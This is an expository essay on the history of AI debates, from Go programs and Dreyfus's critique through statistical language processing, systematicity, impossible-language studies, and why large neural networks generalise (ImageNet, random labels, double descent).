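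In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. A computer that examined 100 million positions a second would need about seven seconds for a full search of six half-moves in chess, and about four weeks in Go. Pruning would help in both games, but six half-moves is not far to look ahead in Go, where the fate of a group of stones can depend on dozens of moves.

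Evaluating positions was an even greater problem. Go stones are all alike, so a program can't add up the value of the pieces as it can in chess, and a stone's value depends on others across the board. Nobody managed to write rules that judged positions quickly and well. Strong players often said that a move looked right without being able to explain why, which is close to what Dreyfus had described.

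From 2006, Go programs improved by playing many partly random games to the end from each position and favouring the moves that won most often. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, needs no handwritten evaluation function. Programs that used it reached strong amateur level, but professionals still beat them easily without a handicap.

Forecasts remained cautious. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014, two years before a program beat one of the world's best players, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take about ten years, though he did not like making predictions.

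AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, added neural networks to Monte Carlo search. DeepMind built it in stages:

1. It trained a "policy network" on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. Given a position, the network estimated how likely an expert was to choose each move. Its top choice matched the human's 57% of the time.
2. It improved a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, strengthening the tendencies that led to wins.
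3. It used positions from such games to train a "value network", which estimated from the board alone who would win.
4. During a game, the policy network directed the search towards promising moves. The program judged the positions it reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast game played to the end.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because its neural networks chose them better. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, still expected to beat it 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1 in March 2016. He won only the fourth game, after an unexpected move that AlphaGo answered badly. In 2017 AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0.

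### Was Dreyfus refuted?

Deep Blue refuted Dreyfus's forecast that significant progress in chess would need an entirely different sort of computer. It was a digital computer that searched through positions, which he had thought would not be enough. But we can learn little from its success about how people play. Kasparov could not have examined 100 million positions a second, so he must have chosen which ones to examine in some other way, and Dreyfus may have been right about how he did it.

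Go gives him more support. Hand-written rules for judging positions had failed, and a program beat the best players only after it had learned its judgement from examples and practice. The clearest evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned without any human games. When DeepMind let the network choose moves without search, which resembles zeroing in without counting out, it was rated only slightly below the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. With search, it was far stronger.

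Dreyfus had quoted with approval the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that recognising patterns might require a new type of computer, whose individual components would not do simple, easily described jobs. The units of a trained neural network fit that description quite well, but the network is a program that an ordinary digital computer can run, and AlphaGo ran on such computers. Dreyfus was largely right that people could not write down the rules of expert judgement, but he was wrong to infer that a digital computer could not acquire that judgement.

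Dreyfus maintained his wider case after Deep Blue's victory, arguing that chess is a closed game, cut off from the rest of life, where enough calculation can make up for a lack of insight. This argument was consistent with his 1965 concession about formal games, but not with his forecast. In the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he had also responded to the revival of neural networks. He accepted that they showed how a system might act skilfully without a theory of its subject, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and bodies.

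His own example in 1965 was betting on horses, where it might matter that a horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list all such facts in advance. Chess and Go do not test whether a machine can cope without such a list, because the rules and the board contain everything relevant.

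## Does language need hand-written rules, or can it be learned from examples?

Dreyfus thought computers would struggle wherever nobody can list the relevant facts in advance, and language often seems to be such a case. Communications of the ACM credits Anthony Oettinger with two sentences that illustrate the problem, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". In the first, "flies" is a verb, but in the second it is part of an insect's name. Readers can tell because they know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't.

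Supporters of symbolic AI concluded that people would have to write the grammar rules and the knowledge about the world that a language program needs. Their opponents thought a program could learn what it needed from enough examples.

This was an engineering dispute about how to build machines that transcribe speech or translate. Scientists were also debating whether the human mind works by applying rules to symbols. The two disputes need different evidence, because a machine might translate well by a method that no person uses.

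### Speech recognition and translation

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky gave an influential argument against purely statistical methods. Simple statistical models predicted each word from the few words before it. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. Nobody had said either one, so a model that only counts word sequences has no basis for scoring the first higher. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) write in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that many linguists still conclude from this example that no system trained on strings of words can capture the structure of language.

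IBM turned to speech recognition in the 1970s, hoping for a new market for its mainframe computers. Frederick Jelinek's group there built a system that compared possible transcriptions of a recording and chose the one with the highest value of

P(words) × P(sound | words)

The first factor is the probability of that sequence of words in English, and the second is the probability of the recorded sound if those were the words. "I ate too much" and "I ate two much" sound the same, so only the first factor can separate them. It is higher for "I ate too much" because "much" often follows "too" and hardly ever follows "two", so the program doesn't need a rule about numbers or adverbs.

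Estimating these probabilities took a great deal of text, which was hard to find before the web. The group's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence.

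In the late 1980s the group applied the same idea to translation. To translate a French sentence, its program looked for the English sentence with the highest value of P(English) × P(French | English). It estimated the second factor from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. The group submitted a paper to a 1988 conference, and an anonymous reviewer wrote that the field had recognised by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken, adding, "The crude force of computers is not science." The conference accepted the paper anyway.

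The first measured comparisons were close. In United States government tests in 1992 and 1993, judges found translations by IBM's statistical system more fluent but less faithful than those by Systran, a leading rule-based system. But statistical systems could improve with more text and faster computers, without anyone writing more rules. According to Communications of the ACM, statistical methods of working out a sentence's grammar had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research by about 1992. By the end of the decade, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech. Google replaced Systran with its own statistical translation system in 2007 and began moving to neural networks in 2016.

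Meanwhile, Douglas Lenat was testing the opposite approach with Cyc, a project he began in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, as statements in formal logic. He expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would be able to learn the rest by reading. He worked on it until his death in 2023. By then Cyc contained tens of millions of statements and had found some commercial uses, but it still couldn't educate itself. The project showed that this approach was much slower than Lenat had hoped, though one failure can't prove that hand-entered knowledge would never be enough. Over the same period, systems without such a store were learning to handle language.

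The engineering dispute is settled. Machines can transcribe speech and translate without hand-written rules of language, and today's language models can hold long and fluent conversations without them. But some linguists still make a version of the reviewer's complaint that this was not science. They accept that the machines work but deny that they reveal anything about how people use language.

### The past tense of English verbs

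English verbs were an early test case in the dispute about minds. Most form the past tense by adding "-ed", but some, such as "come" and "sing", are irregular. Children who have been saying "came" often start saying "comed" for a while, and both children and adults can easily give a past tense for an invented verb such as "wug". This looks like good evidence that people learn a rule.

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a neural network that they said could learn both kinds of verb without any explicit rules. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, explain how it worked:

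1. It split a verb into overlapping groups of three sounds. For a word like "cat", these would be start-c-a, c-a-t and a-t-end.
2. It described each group by features of the sounds, such as whether they were vowels.
3. A single layer of adjustable weights converted the features of the present tense into predicted features of the past tense.
4. The researchers drew up a list of plausible answers, such as "broke", "brake" and "braked" for "break", and took the one that best matched the predicted features.

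The network was essentially a large perceptron and learned by Rosenblatt's procedure rather than by backpropagation. The researchers used 506 verbs, 98 of them irregular.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long rebuttal in 1988. They estimated that the network ranked the right past tense first for only about 67% of verbs. Some of its errors were also unlike children's. It produced "ated" for "eat", a blend that children rarely make, and often treated regular verbs as irregular, as in "pang" for "ping".

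Critics also objected to the design. Splitting words into groups of three sounds loses information. In the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" means straight and "algalgal" means ramrod straight, but both words contain the same groups. Splitting also hides similarities between words. "Slit" and "silt" differ only in the order of two sounds, but they have no groups in common.

Rumelhart and McClelland had also reported that their network went through a phase, as children do, of producing forms like "comed". Pinker and Prince pointed out that this happened because the researchers had trained it on irregular verbs first and then added many regular ones at once. Children hear a steady mixture of both.

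Pinker and Prince thought that people use a rule for regular verbs and memorise the irregular ones. Their criticism of neural networks led many linguists to dismiss the approach altogether for decades.

Kirov and Cotterell repeated the test with a modern design, in which one network reads the sounds of a verb in order and another produces the past tense one sound at a time. This design doesn't need groups of three sounds or a list of candidate answers. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and set aside a tenth for the final test. The system got 98.9% of the unfamiliar regular verbs right. It got only 28.6% of the unfamiliar irregular ones right, but its mistakes were the kind people make, such as "throwed". A rule-learning program got every regular verb right and every irregular one wrong, even those in its training data.

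They also compared both programs with people on invented verbs. Given "rife", people might say "rifed" or "rofe". The network's probabilities were a slightly better match than the rule-learning program's scores for how often people gave each form.

That last result did not hold up well. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, confirmed the network's high accuracy on real verbs. But when they trained it 20 times from different random starting weights, its correlation with people's answers for regular forms ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. Kirov and Cotterell's figure, from one network, was towards the top of that range. Because each network might be better treated as one person, they also pooled the answers of 50 networks, but the older rule-learning program still fitted the human data better on six of eight measures.

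Corkery and colleagues also found that the networks' answers for invented verbs were most like people's after only a tenth of the training, when the networks got 6.5% of real irregular verbs right. Adults know the real verbs, so the networks did not match adults on real and invented verbs at the same time.

So Pinker and Prince were right about the 1986 network, but not every neural network has the failings they measured, and a network can learn the past tense. We still don't know whether people learn it the same way, and in the 2019 comparison a program that uses rules matched people best.

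### Is thought systematic?

Also in 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against networks as models of the mind. They said that human thought is systematic, meaning that some abilities always come together. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example that anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".

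This is easy to explain for a symbolic system, which represents the first sentence as something like introduced(Ann, Bill, Claire), with separate symbols for the relation and the three people. A system that can build that can also build introduced(Bill, Claire, Ann) from the same symbols. A neural network doesn't have to represent Ann, Bill or introducing separately, so its ability to handle one sentence doesn't guarantee that it can handle the other.

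Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, and thought the brain might even use networks to run a symbolic system. But they wanted to know why all human minds are systematic. If a language had only four sentences, a network could store them as a list, and that might be the most efficient way, but the list wouldn't explain why everyone who knows any of the sentences knows all four.

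Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge a weakness in the argument. A symbolic system could have a rule that only Ann may do the introducing, and it would not be systematic. They reply that such a system needs an extra, arbitrary restriction, whereas ordinary symbolic systems are systematic by default. Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main opponents, agreed that systematicity comes automatically with symbols and takes ingenuity to get from a network, but he thought suitably designed networks could explain it.

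### Learning to jump

Most later work tested how networks behave, which is easier to measure. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network had to translate into lists of actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the right answer is to turn left twice, jump once and walk three times.

They tried 180 versions of the networks then common in translation. When they chose the test commands at random, the best version got 99.8% right. They then trained networks on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48, and the best score fell to 20.8%.

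The third test came closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The training data included "jump" only on its own, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations. Anyone who knows what "jump" and "run twice" mean can work out "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. Adding 32 different combinations with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy to 88.4%, so the networks could learn the pattern, but only from many more examples than a person would need.

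*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the SCAN test does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reported that networks of another type did better on SCAN, but that their errors followed no clear pattern, which suggested that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

Six years later, the same two researchers reported a success in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). They used a standard network design but changed the training. They gave the network 100,000 small artificial languages, each with its own words and rules. In each one, it saw a few examples and had to answer questions about new combinations, so it practiced working out a language from limited evidence. After training, they fixed its weights and gave it a language it had not seen.

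They gave 25 people the same task. In this language "dax" might mean a red circle and "dax fep" three red circles. After 14 examples, people answered new questions correctly 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. The researchers had deliberately included humanlike errors in the network's training, at about the rate people made them, which makes the close match less impressive. But when they had the network choose its best answer each time, its most systematic version made no errors.

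A version of this training also worked on SCAN's "jump" test, where the same kind of network with ordinary training got less than 1% right. The training did not help with longer sequences.

| SCAN test | Best network, 2017 | Network with new training, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection of commands | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| New combinations with "jump" | 1.2% | 99.78% |
| Longer sequences of actions | 20.8% | 0% |

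Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, though they also said the network could not handle kinds of generalisation it had not practised. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, objected that the method works only in a very narrow set-up.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested the version that had made no errors. They kept the examples and asked 100 different questions. The network answered 51 of them correctly no matter which words were assigned to which colours, but it always got 25 wrong. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word that meant "repeat five times" but not one that meant "repeat nine times". It also failed when the word meant "repeat once", which only requires leaving the input unchanged.

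These results refute the claim that this network is perfectly systematic. They don't show that it is less systematic than people, because nobody tested people on the new questions. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and they are very likely right about "repeat nine times".

They also argue that even a perfect score would not meet the original challenge, since it wouldn't explain why human minds are systematic. Lake and Baroni suggest that people become systematic through practice. Children do get better at learning and combining words as they grow up, and *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that networks trained across many tasks can, like people, learn rules better when examples of the same kind come together. But Lake and Baroni's network practised on 100,000 artificial languages, which no child does, and they agree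 that their procedure is not a realistic account of childhood.

### Impossible languages

Pinker and Prince had also objected that the 1986 network could easily learn to reverse a word, turning "brag" into "garb", although no human language forms words this way. Chomsky and others later made a similar complaint about language models.

The linguist Mark Liberman explains in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) that Chomsky believes no fundamental part of language comes from experience, whether the individual's own or the species' experience passed on through the genes. This is a stronger claim than that knowledge of language is inborn. The AI researcher Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that as a student he had read Chomsky's debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget and decided that Chomsky must be wrong because "we learn everything". According to the Language Log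 post, LeCun had mistaken Chomsky's view for the weaker claim.

On this view, the human mind permits only certain kinds of language. For example, grammar rules depend on how words group into phrases, never on counting words. In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the New York Times that language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, the models could not explain why human languages are the way they are.

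In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Chomsky and others had cited only one experimental paper for this claim, and that the paper was on an older type of network. They tested the claim by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on English and on altered versions of English. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, and in others they reversed part or all of it. In the versions that required counting, they replaced the verb's ending with a marker four words later, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf" followed by the marker.

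They measured learning by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. GPT-2 always did best on the version closest to ordinary English and worst on random shuffles. The gap was very small for the counting languages, but a closer test showed that the model predicted the marker better when the marker came right after the verb. The model still learned the counting rules, but less well.

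This counts against "equal facility" as a general claim, but random shuffles are a poor test of it. A random order has no pattern to learn, so any learner would find it harder. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the difficult languages in such studies were simply more complex or random, and that models learned many of the others about as easily as real ones.

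Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the test to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, with six altered versions of each. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. It usually learned real languages more easily than versions with neighbouring words swapped, but in seven of the nine languages it did no better on the real version than on one with every sentence reversed.

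The two studies used the same kind of model but split text into words differently and trained with different settings. Ziv and colleagues admit that such choices could change the result, and argue that a good measure of what is natural for a model should not be so sensitive to them. This is an equally fair criticism of the 2024 study and their own. Both teams also used a model far smaller than current ones, and linguists don't agree on exactly which languages are impossible, so neither result settles Chomsky's claim.

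The evidence against the older argument, from 1957, is stronger. To turn "The boy who can swim is tired" into a question, an English speaker moves "is", the verb of the main clause, and not "can", which comes first. Early networks trained on such examples learned to move the first verb. But Futrell and Mahowald describe later networks that were trained on the same sentences with a different objective and learned the rule based on sentence structure. A system trained only on strings of words can therefore learn more than which words tend to follow which.

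Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-wrote the 2024 study, do not think that this makes linguistic theory obsolete. They consider the theory the best available description of what people know about their language, and accept that language models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do. Other linguists, including Johan Bolhuis and his co-authors, still call the models useless for linguistics. Many language models also learn from far more words than any child hears, so their success doesn't show that children could learn a language in the same way, and the dispute about human minds remains unsettled.

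## Could very large neural networks generalise to new data?

By the late 1980s researchers could train networks with several layers, but for the next twenty years most of them doubted that very large ones were worth training. They expected training to get stuck at poor solutions, and they expected a network with more weights than training examples to memorise the examples and do badly on new data. Large networks turned out to generalise well, though nobody has fully explained why.

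### Local minima and overfitting

Backpropagation rarely got stuck in a local minimum when it learned exclusive-or, but nobody could prove that this would hold for networks with many layers. *Deep Neural Networks* (Bochman, 2017), a set of notes on lectures by Geoffrey Hinton, records the worry that the solutions deep networks reached were "far from optimal". One response was to fall back on models whose training is a convex problem, which has no local minima worse than the best solution.

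Early experience was discouraging. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) quotes an interview in which Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, recalls hearing Hinton speak at Berkeley in about 1981. Norvig and some fellow students built a network that learned exclusive-or. On their first real problem, it ran overnight and through another day without settling on an answer, and they went back to systems based on hand-entered knowledge.

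A training run can also look stuck because the error signal shrinks as backpropagation carries it to earlier layers. At each hidden unit, the signal is multiplied by y(1 − y), where y is the unit's output, and this factor is never more than 0.25. Over ten layers, the product of these factors is at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. Unless the weights are large enough to compensate, the early layers hardly change, even if much better weights lie downhill. Hinton later said this had been a common problem because researchers usually started with weights that were too small.

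The worry about memorising, or overfitting, came from ordinary statistics. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any ten points, including their measurement errors, and may swing wildly in between. A network with a million weights trained on 50,000 examples seemed much more prone to this problem.

### A bound on the error

Statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis did much to create, makes this worry precise. Its central quantity is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rates on its training data and on new data of the same kind (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*).

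The simplest bound on the gap applies when training chooses from a fixed list of N possible models. Suppose we pick one model in advance and try it on m random examples. The chance that its error rate on them differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). But training picks a model after seeing the examples, so we need all N models to be safe at once, and the chance that at least one of them misleads us is up to N times as large. If we accept a 5% risk of that, solving for ε gives

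gap ≤ √((ln N + ln 40) / 2m)

A computer typically stores each weight as 32 binary digits, so a model with p weights has at most 2³²ᵖ possible settings. With 50,000 training examples, the bound works out as follows:

| Weights | ln N | Largest possible gap, according to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 222 | 5 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 22,181 | 47 percentage points |
| 1,649,402 | 36.6 million | 1,913 percentage points |

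The last row uses the size of a real network that classifies small pictures. The bound in that row is above 100%, the highest possible error rate, so it doesn't limit that network's error. Reducing the bound to 10 percentage points would take about 1.8 billion examples.

Theorists have subtler ways to measure how flexible a class of models is. The best known is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, this dimension also grows with the number of weights, so it leads to the same problem.

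An error bound covers the worst case, so a network with a bound above 100% may still do well on real data. Even so, many researchers preferred methods that came with a useful guarantee.

### Support vector machines

The leading method of that kind, the support vector machine, came from the same Bell Labs group as some of the best neural networks. Larry Jackel ran the group, Yann LeCun built networks there that read handwritten digits, and Vapnik shared an office with Isabelle Guyon. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon recalls "heated discussions" with Vapnik, who was promoting an algorithm from the 1960s. The support vector machine resulted when Guyon's husband, Bernhard Boser, spent the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley programming that algorithm.

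In its basic form, a support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the straight line that leaves the widest possible margin on each side. A straight line can't solve exclusive-or, a limitation that the dispute over perceptrons had made famous, so Vapnik suggested adding products of the inputs as extra features. With x₁x₂ added, the sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the right answer in all four cases.

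A 400-pixel picture has 80,200 products of two pixels, counting squares. Guyon proposed a shortcut called the kernel trick. The algorithm only uses the similarity between pairs of pictures, and multiplying two pictures pixel by pixel, adding up the results and squaring the total quickly compares all their products at once. Vapnik resisted at first, because the idea came from a rival team at his old institute in Russia, but Boser tried it and it worked.

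Support vector machines avoided both objections to large networks. Their training is a convex problem, and Vapnik's theory could bound their error using the width of the margin, however many features they had. Hinton criticised them as perceptrons in a clever new form. They learned one layer of weights on top of features fixed by a formula, so they could not learn useful features from the data.

### The bets between Jackel and Vapnik

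On 14 March 1995, Jackel and Vapnik made two bets, each for a dinner, and LeCun witnessed them. Hinton later showed the signed bets in a lecture.

- Jackel bet that by 14 March 2000 people would understand why big neural networks trained on large data sets work well, in the form of clear conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they would not, and added that he would still win if he was the one who worked it out.
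- Vapnik bet that by 14 March 2005 nobody sensible would be using big neural networks like those of 1995. Jackel bet that somebody would.

Despite their disagreement, the two men and the third signatory worked together on *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (1995), a comparison of methods for reading handwritten digits.

Jackel lost the first bet, because no such theory existed in 2000. Vapnik lost the second, because LeCun, Hinton and others were still training networks of this kind in 2005. Hinton thought both had misjudged what was holding networks back, which was that computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets were hundreds of times too small.

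A single sensible user of neural networks was enough for Vapnik to lose the bet, so the result understates how well he had judged the field. In an interview for Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, LeCun says that neural networks had become "the topic of mockery". He worked on image compression for about five years before returning to neural networks in 2002. In 2007 LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio proposed a workshop at NIPS, the main conference on neural computation, under the new name "deep learning". The organisers rejected it, so the three held an unofficial workshop, and hundreds of people came.

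LeCun thinks the field made a methodological mistake by dismissing neural networks, which worked better, because the available theory didn't cover them. Networks had been reading cheques commercially since the mid-1990s. Norvig now partly agrees, but remembers that people were unimpressed at the time because researchers had adjusted the digit readers so closely to one small data set that they discussed what to change for individual examples.

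### The ImageNet result

Most computer vision researchers designed by hand the features their programs looked for, such as the directions of edges in each part of a picture. LeCun recalls that in about 2011 a leading vision conference rejected a paper on a network that labelled every pixel in a picture, although it matched the best results and ran fifty times faster than the runner-up. One reviewer asked why anyone would have a network learn features they could build in.

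Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley and one of the sceptics, told Hinton that networks would have to succeed on the realistic data sets that vision researchers used. The largest was ImageNet, whose annual contest supplied about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture and was marked wrong if none was right.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the ImageNet contest with a network of eight layers and 60 million weights, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It was a convolutional network, a design LeCun had developed, which applies the same small feature detectors all over a picture. Their entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team, which used hand-designed features. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks,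 two of which had also trained on extra ImageNet pictures, but a single network without the extra pictures had an error rate of only 18.2%.

The worry about overfitting had some basis. Choosing one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 binary digits, so the labels on the 1.2 million training pictures contained about 12 million binary digits of information to fix 60 million weights. The team saw substantial overfitting until they added shifted and mirrored copies of each picture to the training data and used "dropout". Dropout switches off a random half of the units in certain layers for each training example, so that the network can't depend on any particular combination of units.

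They also replaced the smooth curve in each unit with a simpler function, which outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive total unchanged. Its slope is 1 whenever the unit is active, so it does not shrink the error signal at each layer as the logistic curve does. In a test, a smaller network trained six times faster with this function than with a traditional smooth curve.

### Would it work for object detection?

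The organisers presented the results at a workshop in Florence that October. Their slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, list a half-hour discussion after the winning team's talk. LeCun recalls that the room was packed and that Krizhevsky did not explain what a convolutional network was, although only a handful of people there knew.

The audience accepted the scores but disagreed about what they meant. Some asked what guaranteed that training would keep finding good minima. According to *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013), the central issue was whether the success would carry over to object detection on another benchmark, PASCAL VOC. There, a program had to find every object of 20 types and draw a box around each one, whereas ImageNet's classification task only required it to name what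 was in a picture.

Malik and three Berkeley colleagues, including Ross Girshick, designed a system called R-CNN to find out. It worked in three stages:

1. An existing program proposed about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretched or squeezed each region to a standard size and fed it into a network much like Krizhevsky's, which described it with 4,096 numbers.
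3. A separate support vector machine for each type of object scored those numbers.

PASCAL VOC had too few labelled pictures to train such a large network, so the team first trained it on ImageNet, a step called pretraining, and then continued training it on PASCAL pictures.

The standard score for detection is mean average precision, which is 100% for a program that finds every object and raises no false alarms. On the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC, R-CNN scored 53.7%. An older system that used the same method to propose regions, but described them with hand-designed features, scored 35.1%. To avoid tuning their system to the test, Girshick and colleagues submitted each of its two main versions for scoring only once. On ImageNet's detection test, which had 200 types of object, R-CNN scored 31.4%, and the previous best system, also a convolutional network, scored 24.3%.

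This answered the question from the workshop. Malik accepted the result and later wrote that fears of overfitting had been exaggerated. The rest of the field also changed quickly. LeCun says, with some exaggeration, that in 2012 the leading vision conference would not accept a paper that used neural networks, and by 2014 it would not accept one that didn't.

### The gelato bet

Unlike the older system, R-CNN used the million or so labels that people had added to ImageNet. Alexei Efros, another vision researcher at Berkeley, thought networks could soon do without them. He made a bet with Malik, which Hays describes in the lecture *"Unsupervised" Self Supervised Deep Learning*. Malik would buy Efros one gelato if, by 23 September 2015, a method existed that could "match or beat the performance of R-CNN" on PASCAL VOC detection without extra human labels for pretraining.

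Efros, Carl Doersch and Abhinav Gupta cut two neighbouring patches from each picture and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second had occupied relative to the first. The network has to learn something about cats to place an ear relative to a cat's eye, and nobody has to label the pictures.

The network sometimes identified which part of a picture a patch came from by its colour fringes, which appear because camera lenses bend colours by slightly different amounts. The researchers had to remove clues like this so that the network would learn about objects instead.

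On PASCAL VOC 2007, this kind of pretraining raised an R-CNN system's score from 40.7% to 46.3%, but pretraining with ImageNet labels gave 54.2%, so Efros lost the bet.

The goal was less clear than the terms suggest. With a larger network and better starting weights, pretraining on patches scored 61.7%, beating the 58.5% Girshick and colleagues had reported for R-CNN on the 2007 test. But the larger network scored 68.6% with labels, so labels were still clearly better.

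That changed in 2019, when Kaiming He and colleagues, including Girshick, reported a method of pretraining without labels that did better on PASCAL VOC detection than pretraining with ImageNet labels. Hénaff, Koppula and colleagues (2021) also reported closing the gap between pretraining with and without labels, when they pretrained networks on more complex pictures and then transferred them to PASCAL. Efros was right that labels were unnecessary, but he expected the proof about four years too early, and Hays calls the bet "just a bit premature".

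### Random labels

The successes showed that large networks could generalise, but not whether something had prevented them from memorising. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by replacing the labels on the training pictures with random ones. A picture of a frog might now be labelled "truck", and a network could learn that label only by memorising it.

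The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories, with 50,000 of the pictures reserved for training. The two networks in the table were trained without dropout or other standard precautions against overfitting. One is a version of Inception, a convolutional network, and the other is a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

| Network | Weights | Training labels | Correct on training pictures | Correct on new pictures |
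|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | 1,649,402 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain | 1,735,178 | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain | 1,735,178 | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Both networks could memorise the whole training set. Networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on new pictures. But Inception did well on new pictures when it was trained on true labels, even though it had the same capacity to memorise.

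This result rules out explanations that depend only on the network, the training procedure and the number of pictures. All three were the same whether Inception was trained on true labels or random ones, and with random labels its generalisation gap was about 90 percentage points. A bound based only on these factors has to allow for the random case, so it cannot guarantee a gap much smaller than 90 points. A useful explanation must take into account how real pictures relate to their labels.

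The number of weights does not explain the difference between the two networks either. They were about the same size and both fitted the training data perfectly, but Inception did far better on new pictures. Standard precautions against overfitting raised its score only a little, to 89.05%, so they can't have been the main reason it generalised.

The experiment also weakens the objection that training would get stuck in poor local minima. Training fitted 50,000 random labels perfectly, so it evidently was not getting stuck, at least in networks this large. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

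*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports, however, that a network trained on random labels still picks up some of the structure of the pictures themselves. This can help it learn real labels later, though in other conditions the earlier training does harm.

### Double descent

Statistics textbooks usually say that as a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises as it begins to overfit. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that the error can then fall again, a pattern they called double descent. In several kinds of model, including small neural networks, the error peaked at about the size where the model could only just fit all its training data, then fell as the model grew further, often to below its earlier minimum. Later that year Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in modern networks for images and translation,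 most clearly when some of the training labels were wrong.

A small example shows how extra weights can help. Suppose the right output is always 0, but the only training example wrongly gives it as 1, and a model multiplies its single input by one weight. If the training input is 0.1, the weight has to be 10 to fit the example, and a new input of 1 then produces an output of 10.

Now suppose the model has a second input with its own weight, and this input was 1 in the training example. Many pairs of weights fit the example, and the smallest pair is about 0.1 and 1. If both inputs are 1 in a new case, the output is about 1.1. The larger model has fitted the same mistake perfectly, but the mistake distorts its new prediction much less.

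The benefit depends on whether training finds small weights among all those that fit the data. In linear models like this one, gradient descent does so if it starts from zero. Many researchers suspect that it also tends towards simple solutions in deep networks.

### How much theory explains

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this idea is not yet an explanation. The classical theorems link good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer accounts instead call an individual model simple, for example because it has small weights or a short description. No theorem shows that this kind of simplicity leads to low error on new data. They think the word "simplicity" makes a large assumption look like a familiar principle.

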